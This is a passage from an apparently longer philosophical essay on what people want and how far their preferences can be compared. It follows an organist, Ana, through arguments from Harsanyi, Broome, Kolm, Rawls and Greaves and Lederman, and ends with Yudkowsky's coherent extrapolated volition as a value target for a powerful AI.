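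It can be equally hard to tell what a person wants. The sceptic retells a story, supposedly true, about a psychology professor who paced as he lectured. His students agreed to look interested whenever he moved to the left and bored whenever he moved to the right. By the end of term he was giving his whole lecture from the front left corner, and he was surprised when they asked him why. He may have wanted to stand in the corner or to have an attentive audience. The two descriptions no longer fit his behaviour equally well the following term, when new students pay attention wherever he stands and he still goes to the corner.

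Our intuitions about such cases do not seem to follow one rule. Evolution gave people a desire for sex because it led to children, but we don't think a couple who use contraception have misunderstood what they want. We go by the desire they feel and ignore its biological purpose. If we did the same with food, the desire for fat, sugar and salt would be a true human value, even if it led people in a modern town to eat badly. And if people have evolved to fear snake-like shapes, we would have to respect that fear even in a world full of friendly mechanical snakes.

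The sceptic concludes that a value is a combination of stated beliefs, ways of reasoning and an environment, and that changing any of these produces a different value. On this view, the only reliable way to make something with human values would be to make more humans. Studying more behaviour would not help to choose between the rival descriptions, because they agree in all the circumstances that behaviour comes from.

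Ana's case has the same structure. She has only ever played one organ, in one church, for one congregation. Until the roof fell in, her behaviour was therefore equally consistent with wanting to play that organ, to play sacred music, or to serve the parish.

Some of the sceptic's examples are weaker than they look. As a commenter pointed out, we can accept that people truly like sugar, without reclassifying the liking as a mistake, and still advise them to eat less of it because they also want to be healthy. The sceptic also accepts that the number of value systems consistent with human values grows as the agent and the environment become more different from ours. But if ambiguity grows with the size of the change, small changes should produce little of it. If the parish replaces the organ's cracked bellows, Ana clearly still has what she wanted. The argument is much more worrying if Ana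 becomes far more intelligent than if she only has to find another instrument by Sunday.

Unlike a moth, Ana can also tell us what she wants. The sceptic would answer that she can report only what she believes her values to be, and that the professor's report would have been wrong too. So we might ask her to try the keyboard for a month, which would give us new evidence from the circumstances in which the descriptions conflict. The evidence would be imperfect, since a month of playing in the hall might make her attached to it. But the professor's students could have learned a good deal about him by moving to another room.

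Other writers look for a person's values outside her conscious mind. A professor who studies minds and brains argues that bodies have implicit values, because they keep blood pressure, blood sugar and temperature within certain limits without the brain knowing much about it. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and 0.5 per cent of its cells, so it would have very few votes in a democracy of organs. On this view, a self-driving car that had to crash should take account of the particular body inside, and might protect a scholar's eyes and hands or a dancer's knees.

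The car example seems to show instead that how much a part of the body matters depends on what the person wants. Knees matter more to the dancer than to the scholar because she wants to dance, not because of any difference in the knees themselves. Anyone trying to help her needs facts about her body, but these are facts about what will serve her wants, as the facts about dehydration were for Lonnie. If Ana fasts in Lent, her body will counteract the effects by releasing stored sugar, but it would be odd to count this as a preference against the fast.

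*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes replacing Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition with evolved moral intuitions, because evolutionary psychology can explain why people value what they do. Evolutionary psychology could also provide a theory of error, since it predicts that people's responses will misfire in conditions unlike those in which they evolved. According to the post, these intuitions give only a rough and partial ordering of outcomes. They clearly rank killing all humans as bad and favour fairness, but provide little or no basis for preferring one geography of Jupiter's moons to another.

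The ordering doesn't help with Ana's case, because no evolved intuition distinguishes a pipe organ from an electric keyboard. We could speculate that people make music together because it once strengthened their groups, and describe her want by that function. But that description is so general that the village football club would fit it equally well. It would also apply to Ana's sister and nearly everyone else, because the function belongs to the species. An account of what humans have in common may be useful for other purposes, but it can't explain why Ana would be miserable as the football club's goalkeeper.

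### Explaining an attachment or replacing it

People sometimes adopt more general descriptions of their own wants. *Value systematization* describes how an agent learns to represent its previous values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. The post compares this with science, where Newton's mechanics turned out to be a special case of general relativity. Someone who systematises her values has to balance simplicity against keeping the values she already has, which the post calls conservatism, much as a scientist balances simplicity against fit with the data.

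Utilitarianism is the post's clearest example. Utilitarians begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and gives answers where they were unclear. But it requires conclusions that most people find hard to accept, so it appeals to those who care much more about simplicity than about conservatism. A person may start out valuing honesty for its own sake, become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and begin to lie whenever lying is useful. The general principle that at first explained why honesty was good has then replaced honesty as what she values for its own sake.

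Ruthenis, commenting on the post, doubted that a clear-headed agent who values three things for their own sake would start to value a fourth instead because it accounts for them all. She might use the fourth as a shortcut, but she would keep checking it against the original three. Someone who loves Alice and Bob might work to improve the whole economy and still be doing it for them. People do drift towards their shortcuts, but he attributed this to the way human values keep changing throughout life, and thought an ideal agent would never confuse the shortcut with the goal.

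Ruthenis replied that specific values are often too vague to serve as a fixed standard. Two moral rules may conflict, and a person who has only the rules has no settled way of choosing between them. Even a value about something as simple as a gear in a machine can be unclear. Someone may want a certain gear to keep turning and then realise that she actually cares about whichever gear drives the piston. Ruthenis called this a discovery about what she had valued all along. He also argued that if her understanding of the gear was correct and no other value conflicted with this one, merely learning about the rest of the machine would give her no reason to change what she valued.

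Both descriptions could apply to Ana's organ. If restorers have replaced a few pipes every decade, she may be surprised to learn how little of the original is left. She might realise that she never cared about the metal, only about the instrument that accompanies these services. In that case, the more general description corrects a mistaken idea of what she wants. But she might not realise this, and might tell people that she "likes music" only because it is easier to say. A helper who then offered her a ukulele would be mistaking a convenient summary for a discovery about what she wants.

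*Value systematization* also describes the opposite process, which it calls concretisation. Someone may begin by caring about friendship in general and gradually come to care mainly about a few particular friends. Most lasting attachments probably develop roughly this way. At fifteen, Ana may have wanted to play any instrument, and might have become a pianist if there had been a piano teacher in the next village. After she has played the same organ for thirty years, "she wants to make music" describes her less well than it did then. The post also notes that people rarely feel any need to systematise their taste in food, so Ruthenis's diners may never think of themselves as lovers of tasty food in general.

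Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, explains why an attachment might not transfer even to a better substitute. He defends a bias towards keeping valuable things over replacing them with more valuable ones. A person can value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, and not only for the amount or kind of value in it. She can also value it for its special relation to her. Ana's organ may have a wheezy low register that she would not exchange for a finer one, and her late father may have taught her to play on it. A better organ in the next valley would have more of whatever makes organs good, but it would not have that register or that connection to her father.

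The same reasons apply more obviously to people. Ana wants to live near her sister, and it would be a mistake to describe this as wanting to live near an agreeable woman of about her own age. If a funnier and more considerate neighbour moved in next door, Ana might be delighted, but she would still miss her sister. Cohen's bias can be excessive, as when a person stays loyal to a friend who treats her badly and would be better off with new friends. But her loyalty is excessive because the friendship has become bad for her, not merely because better friends are available.

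Describing a person's wants very generally can make all of their attachments replaceable. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagines that he is married to Sam and devoted to his family, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove these desires and leave him wanting only to read about science. He is already happy, but the pill would make him happier, and more of his desires would be satisfied over his lifetime. If what he ultimately wants is to have satisfied desires, he should take the pill and leave Sam.

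The post argues that if Arneson prefers not to take the pill, taking it could be worse for him, even though he would be glad afterwards. One objection is that people are often wrong about what is good for them, for instance when they neglect how they will feel later. The post replies that such people overlook attitudes they have now or will have. The attitudes that would favour the pill will exist only if he takes it, so he neglects nobody's wishes, including his own, by refusing.

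Another objection is that lives with such different desires can't be compared. Arneson himself wrote that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. According to the post, the friend's own good would then seem to give us no reason to stop someone from slipping the pill into the friend's coffee.

The post favours a "preference-affecting" view, on which it is good to satisfy the preferences people have but neutral to create new ones and satisfy those. This protects Arneson's marriage, but the view may be too restrictive. Someone who has never tasted pineapple has no preference for it, and on a strict version of the view she gains nothing by acquiring one. The natural reply is that she already wants to eat things she enjoys, and pineapple would satisfy that want. This general want seems real, so even a defender of particular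 attachments must appeal to some general wants, and must distinguish them from general descriptions that merely happen to be true of a person.

### What would satisfy Ana

Ana's wants differ in generality. She wants an income, and almost any honest income would do, but she also wants to live near one particular person. Her want to play lies somewhere between these, and we could explore it by asking which substitutes she would accept and how she would regard them. If the parish installed a similar organ in the same church, she might soon think of it as hers. She might gladly play an organ in another town, but as a visitor. If she took up pottery, she might enjoy it very much and still say that she had given up music.

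That last answer is important because people often accept substitutes without thinking they have got what they wanted. Suppose the church is beyond repair. Ana may decide that the keyboard in the hall is the best she can hope for, and be right. A helper who started from "she wants to make sacred music" would have been right to suggest it, since a general description can turn up options nobody had considered. But her acceptance doesn't show that the keyboard was the kind of thing she had wanted all along, or that losing the organ didn't matter to her. If the parish later raised the money to rebuild the church, someone who believed that would see no reason to ask her whether she wanted to go back.

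Her refusals need interpreting too. She may reject the keyboard because she remembers the tinny ones of her childhood and has never heard a modern one. Hearing it would correct a factual mistake, and she might change her mind. But if she listens carefully, agrees that it sounds beautiful and still doesn't want it, a helper who keeps insisting that she "really" just wants to make music has stopped describing her want and is proposing that she exchange it for another, which she can reasonably refuse.

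## When everyone's preferences become the same

The two diners agreed only because "tasty food" didn't specify the dishes. Some economists have tried to reach agreement by adding detail to the description instead. Ana would rather spend her days in a church than in a bank, and Ben, a banker, prefers the bank. But suppose we describe each life together with the tastes, character and upbringing of the person living it. Ana and Ben would then compare the life of a monk who loves the cloister with that of a banker who loves the bank. If the descriptions include everything that made them disagree, they may seem to have nothing left to disagree about.

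A ranking of this sort is an extended preference. It covers whole situations, including who one is and what one wants, such as living Ben's life with Ben's tastes. Harsanyi thought that everyone would have the same extended preferences if the situations were described fully enough, in which case nothing in Ana's final ranking would be unique to her.

### Comparing one person's gains with another's

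Harsanyi needed this agreement because he wanted to add up people's utilities. Suppose the parish can afford either to repair the organ, which Ana wants, or to build a ramp for a neighbour who uses a wheelchair. To find the greater total, someone has to know whether Ana would gain more from the repair than the neighbour would from the ramp. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives an example in which the answer is obvious. A man who gives five dollars to buy a mosquito net for a child loses far less than the child can expect to gain.

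If a person's good consists in getting what she prefers, it is hard to explain what makes a comparison between two people's gains true. Ana prefers the repair to the ramp, and her neighbour prefers the ramp to the repair, but neither ranking shows how her gains compare in size with his. Attaching numbers to the preferences doesn't help, because we could multiply all the neighbour's numbers by a thousand without changing anything he prefers, and his gains would then far outweigh Ana's in the total. Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, points out that this freedom would let us make anyone a dictator by shrinking everybody else's numbers almost to zero.

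Many economists concluded that nobody can compare the well-being of different people. Extended preferences seemed to offer a way to make the comparison, because one person can rank different people's lives. If Ana would rather be the neighbour with his ramp than herself with her organ repaired, she has ranked his situation above her own. People seem to have preferences like this. Greaves and Lederman observe that it makes perfect sense to say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus.

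Ana and Ben may rank the same situations in opposite orders, and it is then unclear why Ana's ranking should determine how well off anyone is. This problem would disappear if everyone ranked the situations alike.

### Putting the causes into the options

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, reconstructs Harsanyi's argument for the agreement. In slightly simplified form, it goes as follows:

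1. A person's preferences over options *x* have causes *c*, such as her biology, upbringing and circumstances. We can write them as a function *u*(*x*; *c*). Anyone subject to the same causes would have the same preferences, so the same function works for everyone.
2. We can include the causes in the description of each option, so that people rank pairs (*x*, *c*).
3. People's preferences over these pairs also have causes. A complete psychology would therefore provide one function that yields each person's ranking of the pairs from the causes that have acted on her.
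4. Since this function is the same for everyone, everyone ranks the pairs alike.

Suppose one man prefers a life of adventure in which he has a taste for adventure, and another prefers a quiet life in which he has a taste for quiet. According to Greaves and Lederman, Harsanyi would say that we need to describe these lives in more detail, and that once we include the history that produced each taste, both men should prefer the same life.

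In *Justice and Equity*, first published in French in 1971, Kolm (1997) argued that if two people's preferences seem to differ, something must cause the difference. He proposed treating this cause as part of what their preferences are about. Their preferences would then have to be identical. He called the result a "fundamental preference" of the society in question, and he thought that if the society included all human beings, this would amount to human nature.

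### The step that fails

The first three steps are plausible if preferences have causes at all, but step 4 does not follow. The function in step 3 has to include the causes twice, as *U*(*x*, *c*; *k*), where *c* is the causes described in the option and *k* is the causes that have actually acted on the person doing the ranking. When Ana considers a banker's life with a banker's upbringing, *c* is the banker's upbringing, while *k* is still her own. The function is the same for everyone, but it gives a different ranking for each value of *k*.

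Invented numbers make this easier to see. Suppose that people judge whole lives, tastes included, by how much devotion and how much prosperity they contain. Everyone uses the formula

*U* = *w* × devotion + (1 − *w*) × prosperity

where the weight *w* depends on the causes that have acted on the person judging. Ana's upbringing has given her a *w* of 0.8, and Ben's has given him 0.2.

| Life | Devotion | Prosperity | Ana's score | Ben's score |
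|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloister, with a monk's tastes | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| Bank, with a banker's tastes | 1 | 9 | 2.6 | 7.4 |

Ana and Ben use the same formula and know exactly which tastes go with each life, yet they rank the lives in opposite order. A psychologist who knew the formula could predict their disagreement but would have no reason to expect it to go away.

Perhaps we could avoid the disagreement by judging each life by its own weight. If the monk's weight *w* is 0.8 and the banker's is 0.2, both lives score 7.4. But the same preferences can be represented by other scores. If we divide everybody's scores by their own *w*, nobody's ranking changes, but the monk's life scores 9.25 and the banker's 37. If we divide by 1 − *w* instead, the monk's life scores 37 and the banker's 9.25. So the same facts about what people prefer can produce a tie or a win for either life. Broome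 uses a similar calculation to show that the merged scores don't represent anyone's preferences, because they take one number from the monk's scale and another from the banker's.

The mistake is easier to spot in a simpler case of Broome's. Suppose you care more about comfort and less about excitement as you grow older. A function that represents your preferences may then rise with your age whenever you have more comfort than excitement. That doesn't mean you enjoy getting older, because age here explains what you want and is not one of the things you are choosing between.

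People can have preferences about the causes of their preferences. Ana, for example, may be glad she had a religious upbringing. Broome accepts this, but insists that her upbringing then has two separate roles, as a cause of her preferences and as an object of them. Thinking about a different upbringing does not free her from the effects of the one she had. Kolm seems to assume that it would, which Broome calls "a fantasy". Broome himself prefers an academic's life with an academic's character to a financial adviser's life with a financial adviser's character, because he values adding to knowledge. He knows he would not value it in the same way if he were a financial adviser, but he is not one, and he values it now.

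### Nothing left of oneself

Broome finds another argument for agreement mixed in with the causal one. If Ana took on every characteristic of the monk, nothing of her own personality would be left. The monk's life would therefore be exactly as good for her as it is for the monk, and the same is true for Ben or anybody else. So if the monk's life would be better than the banker's for one of them, it would be better for all of them. And if people prefer whatever is better for them, they must all prefer the same life.

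Broome accepts every step of the argument except the last, from what is better to what people prefer. On a preference theory, the monk's life would be better for Ana because she prefers it. But by an earlier step, that life would be as good for her as it is for the monk. Ana's preference would then help determine whether the monk is better off than the banker, even though neither has ever met her.

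One could say instead that well-being is independent of preference, and that rational, informed people prefer what is better for them. Then only their rational, informed preferences would have to agree, and Broome doubts that even these would. He does not think either he or the financial adviser is making a mistake, and he doubts there is any objective fact about which of their lives is better. He suspects that those who expect agreement assume that every good life contains a greater or smaller amount of one thing, such as happiness.

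In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) uses the failure of the programme to argue against ordinalism, the view that we can learn about people's well-being only from their preferences. He is sure that people can compare their well-being in some way, so if ordinalism rules out such comparisons, it must be false.

### Kolm's answer

Kolm (1995), in *The meaning of "fundamental preferences"*, describes fundamental preferences as "interpersonally comparable, ordinal and eudemonistic". They are eudemonistic because they compare happiness, and ordinal because they rank one person as happier than another without measuring by how much. *Justice and Equity* distinguishes two classical meanings of "preference": the structure of a person's choices, or a scale on which each level stands for a level of some real experience, such as satisfaction or, in reverse, suffering.

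On this second meaning, Broome's case looks less damaging. Broome prefers the academic's life, but his preference doesn't show whether academics are happier than financial advisers. Ana and Ben could look at the evidence and agree that the monk is happier than the banker, even if Ben would never want to be a monk.

The drawback is that the ranking no longer consists of anybody's preferences in the ordinary sense. Ana might learn that bankers are happier than monks and still prefer monastic life, because she wants to serve God more than she wants to be happy. Kolm secures agreement about how happy people are, but their wants differ as much as before. His approach would not suit Harsanyi, at least when Harsanyi argued that people want real success or love and not merely the feeling of having it. But Greaves and Lederman note that elsewhere Harsanyi wrote as if utility were a felt satisfaction.

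Hammond finds two claims in Kolm's position. The first is that a cause of preference can also be an object of preference. Hammond thinks this might be made precise with a suitable mathematical space of "ethical types", though nobody has yet fully constructed one. The second, much stronger claim is that everyone would then have identical preferences, and he finds no formal justification for it. He proposes asking people to choose between lotteries with different chances of becoming different people. For example, Ana might be indifferent between being Ben for certain and having a 30 per cent chance of being the monk and a 70 per cent chance of being the neighbour. Enough choices like this would put all the lives on one scale, but the scale would be Ana's, and Hammond says explicitly that Ben's may differ.

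### Bare persons

Broome objects that the argument for a shared ranking fails, while Rawls asks what people would be like if they shared one. In "Social Unity and Primary Goods", an essay in the collection edited by Sen and Williams, Rawls imagines a society that uses such a ranking as its public standard of who is better off. The ranking takes into account a person's circumstances, such as her income and rights, as well as her abilities, desires and final ends. If it places one citizen above another, every citizen would rather be the higher-ranked one, with that person's ends and character.

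Suppose the ranking scores Ana's life as an organist, with her present tastes, at 7, and would score a life working in a bank, with a banker's tastes, at 8. As a citizen of this society, she agrees that the second life is better, and she has reason to become someone who wants it if she can. Her love of the organ counts because it helps produce the 7, but it gives her no basis for objecting to the higher score for the other life.

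Rawls calls people with this attitude "bare persons". They are committed to no definite conception of the good, and are ready to consider any new convictions and aims, and to abandon their attachments and loyalties, whenever doing so promises a life that ranks higher. Rawls sees this as a loss of individuality, because a bare person's life does not express a character of her own or devotion to particular ends that she has made her own. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose version of the ranking Rawls adapts, had a similar worry. He wrote that reducing someone to a list of qualities denies his individuality "in a deep sense".

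Rawls contrasts this with a society divided between two ways of life. Some citizens value beauty, gentleness and the contemplation of nature, while others value self-discipline, competition and risk. Each group regards the other's way of life with distaste or even contempt. Each can judge the other's way of life only by its own ends, so they have no common ranking. Rawls thinks they can still live together justly if they accept the same principles of justice and compare their shares of primary goods. These are things that citizens need whatever their aims, such as basic liberties, opportunities and income.

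A person can change her mind without becoming a bare person. Rawls expects citizens to revise their aims and holds them responsible for adjusting those aims to the means they can expect to have. Ana could take up banking because she wants to support her sister, or because she has come to see it as a way of serving the valley. In either case she would be judging the new life by something she already cares about, whereas a bare person would take it up for the higher score alone.

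An economist might reply that a public ranking is only a measuring device, which officials could use to decide between the organ and the ramp without expecting Ana to want a banker's tastes. That would weaken Rawls's objection, but the ranking would lose the agreement that was supposed to justify it. If Ana does not accept that the banker's life is better, the officials need some other reason to record it as an 8. Rawls's objection therefore applies most directly to people who hold the shared preference, as Harsanyi argues everyone does.

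Rawls thinks the idea of a bare person makes psychological sense only if we assume, as Sidgwick did, that a person's good is pleasant feeling. We could then compare any two lives by how much of it each contains. Rawls claims only to have traced some of utilitarianism's consequences, not to have shown that it is false or incoherent.

### Adding lives together

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls makes a different and better-known charge, that utilitarianism does not take the distinction between persons seriously. Ana may sensibly endure a painful operation this year to be healthy next year, because she herself will benefit. Making Ana suffer so that Ben can benefit is different, because nothing in her own life then makes up for her loss. The claim that people have distinct lives, which a moral theory must not merge, is called the separateness of persons.

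Sen and Williams explain in their introduction how merging happens. A utilitarian reduces the information about each person to an amount of utility and then adds the amounts together, so the total doesn't show how much each person had. They compare this with a study of national petrol consumption, in which individual petrol tanks matter only for the petrol in them.

Either of Rawls's charges can apply to a theory without the other. Suppose that officials leave everyone's wants as they are, measure them in some acceptable way, and close Ana's church because a car park would please more people. Ana can complain that they have treated her loss as if the drivers' gains made up for it, but not that they have treated her as a bare person, because they never supposed that she would exchange her faith for a better score.

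Kolm's principle of "practical justice" uses fundamental preferences to identify the most miserable people, and gives them priority. It does not add gains and losses together, so no number of pleased people could outweigh the misery of the worst-off person. But if fundamental preferences are supposed to be everyone's own deepest preferences, the theory still seems to imply that, deep down, each person would swap her aims for any that ranked higher.

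### Imagining oneself as someone else

Extended preferences also require Ana to make sense of being Ben. The legal scholar Matthew Adler argues that personal identity limits how far she can do this. His interest is practical, because economists who evaluate policies need some basis for comparing how well off different people are. *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* explains that these economists often assign each person a number for each outcome and treat whoever has the higher number as better off.

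Ana can imagine having Ben's job, and perhaps his tastes. But Ana and Ben are two people, so there is no possible situation in which Ana is Ben. Greaves and Lederman report Adler's view that we can't avoid the problem by ignoring Ben's essential features, since these may affect how well off he is.

Adler therefore replaces empathy, in which Ana imagines being Ben, with sympathy, in which she takes a caring interest in how his life goes. She can then judge whether Ben is better off at the bank than she is at the organ, without pretending she could be him. This is closer to what people do when they worry about their friends. But as Greaves and Lederman point out, a judgement that Ben is better off is a belief and not a preference. A preference theory was supposed to explain what makes that belief true, and appealing to the belief itself can't explain that.

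Alex Voorhoeve, whose proposal Greaves and Lederman also discuss, tries to keep the preference. He imagines someone with amnesia so severe that she has no idea who she is. We could ask whether she would prefer to learn that she is Ana, about to play the organ, or Ben, about to go to the bank. Voorhoeve thinks this approach may fail if a person cannot survive a radical change of psychology, because someone with Ana's preferences might then be unable to suppose that she could turn out to be Ben.

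Greaves and Lederman think that amnesia is unnecessary. They compare extended preferences with beliefs about oneself. A deluded man called Heimson may believe that he is the philosopher Hume, while knowing that Heimson is not Hume. His belief is about his own place in the world, so a complete description of the world from outside would leave it out. Similarly, Ana can prefer occupying Ben's place to occupying the monk's, even though she knows who she is. People often prefer things that they know are not the case, as when a sick person prefers to be well. This seems to show that extended preferences are intelligible, but not that people share them.

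### Greaves and Lederman's trilemma

Greaves and Lederman agree with Broome that they don't. If people's extended preferences differ, a theorist has to combine them into one ranking of who is better off, and there are well-known difficulties in doing this. Greaves and Lederman set those aside and raise another. They think a preference theorist has to accept both of these principles:

- What is better for a person is what she prefers for herself, at least when she is rational and informed.
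- If everyone would rather be one person in one situation than another person in another, the first of those people is better off.

The principles can conflict. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only people there are. Ana always prefers a life at the organ to one at the bank, and Ben always prefers the bank. But both of them admire people who do a job against their own inclinations. They rank the four possible lives, from best to worst, as follows:

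| | Ana's ranking | Ben's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben at the organ | Ana at the bank |
| 2 | Ana at the organ | Ben at the bank |
| 3 | Ana at the bank | Ben at the organ |
| 4 | Ben at the bank | Ana at the organ |

By the principle about a person's own preferences, Ana is better off at the organ than at the bank, and Ben is better off at the bank than at the organ. By the principle about unanimity, Ana at the bank is better off than Ben at the bank, and Ben at the organ is better off than Ana at the organ. Together, the two principles give an order, from better off to worse off, of Ana at the organ, Ana at the bank, Ben at the bank, Ben at the organ, and then Ana at the organ again. This ranking is circular, although Ana and Ben each have a consistent ranking.

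The obvious remedy is Harsanyi's principle of acceptance, which requires everyone to rank Ana's possible situations as Ana does, and Ben's as Ben does. Harsanyi defended it as a way to respect people's own preferences instead of deciding what is good for them. But Ben can respect Ana's preferences without ranking her situations as she does. He can let her choose her own job, and even help her to get it, while thinking that if he had to be Ana, he would rather be Ana at the bank.

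Greaves and Lederman conclude that the programme faces a trilemma. If theorists require only ordinary information and consistency, people like Ana and Ben can keep their rankings. Theorists must then either accept a theory that contradicts what someone rationally prefers for her own life or give up a principle that seems central to it.

Theorists could instead require that a rational person never prefer a life she knows to be worse. This supports the principle of acceptance, since what is better for Ana would follow from Ana's own preferences and Ben would have to accept it. But it does little to make people agree when they compare one person's life with another's, and as long as they disagree, neither life can count as better. If one person in a country rationally regards education as a curse, then an educated person cannot count as better off than an otherwise similar person without an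 education. This would rule out nearly all the comparisons Harsanyi wanted.

The remaining option is to require people's preferences to match exactly the facts about who is better off. Everyone would then have the same extended preferences, as Harsanyi hoped. But those preferences were supposed to determine the facts that they now have to match. Everyone could rank the monk above the banker, or the banker above the monk, and either way their preferences would match the resulting facts. Greaves and Lederman object that such a theory leaves the connection between preference and well-being ungrounded. They recommend that preference theorists stop using extended preferences as the foundation for comparing people's well-being.

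This last option resembles extreme idealisation of a single person. If we make "rational and informed" demanding enough, Ana and Ben will agree, but only because we have built agreement into the definition, not because anything about Ana herself would have led her to it.

### Old preferences and new ones

The same problem can arise for a single person. In another example of Broome's, comfort is addictive. A person who has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement prefers that to the reverse, but if she had 40 units of comfort and 60 of excitement, she would prefer that instead. Her preference is clear in each life, but the two preferences don't provide an overall ranking she could use to choose between the lives.

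In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve asks for a public standard of welfare that each person can, as far as is reasonable, recognise as her own. It should include what she wants for herself and weight those things as she does. This requirement is hard to meet if her preferences change. Suppose that Ana loses her faith, moves to the city and comes to love her work at the bank. Her life has become worse by her old preferences and better by her new ones. She recognises each standard as her own, but at different times.

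If Ana's new preferences took priority because she now has to live with them, then, had she been able to foresee the change, she would have had a reason to welcome any new taste that was easy to satisfy. Rawls finds this attitude in bare persons. Judging only by her old preferences would be no better, since she would have to count every day she enjoyed at the bank as a misfortune.

Greaves and Lederman suggest that a theory of extended preferences could treat Ana before and after the change as two individuals. We could then compare their well-being and combine the results into a judgement of her whole life. But this works only if we already have a way to compare individuals whose preferences differ. Without one, judging whether Ana was right to leave the organ is as difficult as judging whether she is better off than Ben.

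## Extrapolating the values of a whole population

Harsanyi needed everybody to rank all possible lives alike, but coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal in the essay about Fred and the two boxes, needs much less agreement. A very powerful AI would work out what the idealised selves of all living people want, act where they largely agree, and otherwise leave people to decide for themselves. Yudkowsky wanted an aim that fallible programmers could give such a machine without making their own mistakes permanent. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, a reference website to which he contributed, illustrates the worry with the example of the ancient Greeks building the machine. If they had programmed in their own values, it might have spent the future arranging glorious deaths in battle.

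### What the proposal asks

The proposal is to work out what humankind would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were", and had "grown up farther together". Fred needs to know more to pick the right box. Thinking faster covers both thinking for an extra week and having a larger brain.

Making us "more the people we wished we were" means changing a person's wants to fit her wishes about herself. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve and has invented the reason. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky excludes the murder from Fred's volition. This favours one of Fred's desires over another, as most people do with Harriet, who wishes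 she did not want her co-worker to suffer.

Yudkowsky includes the condition about growing up together because he does not want to model the people we would become if we each made all our decisions alone in a padded cell. People grow up among others, and he hopes that company will make them kinder. So the idealised Ana would argue with the idealised Ben and change in response to people the actual Ana has never met.

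The procedure should also count only the desires a person would want it to count, and it should be able to rewrite or replace itself. Yudkowsky calls it an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out which procedure people would prefer. They might prefer to have no such AI.

### Weighing agreement

Some wants are hard to extrapolate because they could develop in several ways. Yudkowsky calls this "spread" and gives the example of a person who has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if she got one but would complain indignantly if she didn't. Ana's view of religion shows spread if she keeps her faith in half of her likely futures and loses it in the rest. It is muddled if she would resent the church both for closing and for staying open.

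Coherence on a question is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wants, with little spread or muddle and no strong disagreement. Strength and clarity matter as well as numbers, so Yudkowsky says that a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. He gives no formula, but suppose that sixty of a hundred villagers would slightly prefer the church bells to be silent on Sundays, ten would be heartbroken to lose them, and thirty don't mind. A vote would silence the bells by sixty to ten. If each of the sixty has a weight of 1 and each of the ten a weight of 8, the ten win by 80 to 60.

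One reason to weigh preferences by their strength is that minorities are then less motivated to fight for control of the AI. Arbital gives the example of vegans. Most people would probably gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligent AI, so a small group that strongly opposed hurting them should be able to prevent it.

But the weights of 1 and 8 bring back the problem that defeated extended preferences, since the villagers' rankings don't show how strongly one person feels compared with another. Arbital appeals to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each participant has limited influence and can use most of it on whatever matters most to her. This avoids measuring feelings, but only by stipulating how much influence each person starts with.

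It should also take more agreement to bring about a particular future than to prevent one. Suppose the valley could develop in a thousand ways. If one is ruled out, people who disagree about the rest lose very little, but choosing one disappoints everyone who wanted any of the other 999. Yudkowsky therefore asks for more consensus before the AI makes something specific happen, and he is especially wary of positive instructions from very distant selves.

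### Second thoughts

Within two days of drafting the essay, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused a procedure for asking people what they want with a world that might be a "Nice Place to Live" while they worked it out. The rules about weighing agreement belonged mainly to the second. If the initial dynamic required broad consensus for every large change, people could hardly remove that requirement, because removing it would take the same consensus. He now thought that a sufficiently strong win should be enough to rewrite the procedure entirely, and that the initial procedure should include the weights only if they would not obstruct such a change.

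This leaves a gap, because a procedure that looks for agreement needs a measure of agreement before it can be used to find out which measure people would prefer. Counting people and weighing the strength of their preferences gave opposite answers about the bells, and could also give opposite answers about which of the two methods to use. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can start from nothing, and that the programmers' choice of a first version may greatly affect the outcome.

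Yudkowsky has since become more doubtful about using the proposal at all. Arbital presents it as the ideal aim for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can make it pursue complicated goals. It advises against using the proposal for a first AI and recommends limited tasks instead. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't attempt it, even with a long time to deliberate.

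The note responds to a flaw that Thomas Cederborg had found in the parliamentary model. In Bostrom's original version, the participants bargain knowing that if they fail to agree, one of them will be made dictator at random. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell would be a hundred times as bad as a heaven would be good. If bargaining fails, an ordinary person has a 99 per cent chance of an outcome worth at most 1 and a 1 per cent chance of one worth −100, so her expected value is at best 0.99 − 1, or −0.01. She would do better to give the cruel 1 per cent all the resources in return for a promise not to hurt anyone, which would be worth 0 to her. A system designed to protect minorities with strong feelings could therefore give this minority control of the whole future.

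A different starting point for the bargaining would remove this flaw. But in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg argues that the underlying problem is inherent in the idea of an AI that does what a group wants.

### Agreeing first or idealising first

Armstrong thinks that coherence and extrapolation conflict, because the more we extrapolate people's values, the harder it becomes to find agreement. His LessWrong post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* compares a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian. We can infer little from their ideologies about whether they are rude or compassionate in daily life, more about how they vote and which charities they support, and most about what they would do with complete power over the universe. Armstrong expects each one's paradise to be hell for the others. Extrapolation asks people to be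 more the people they wish they were, which would draw them towards these ideals.

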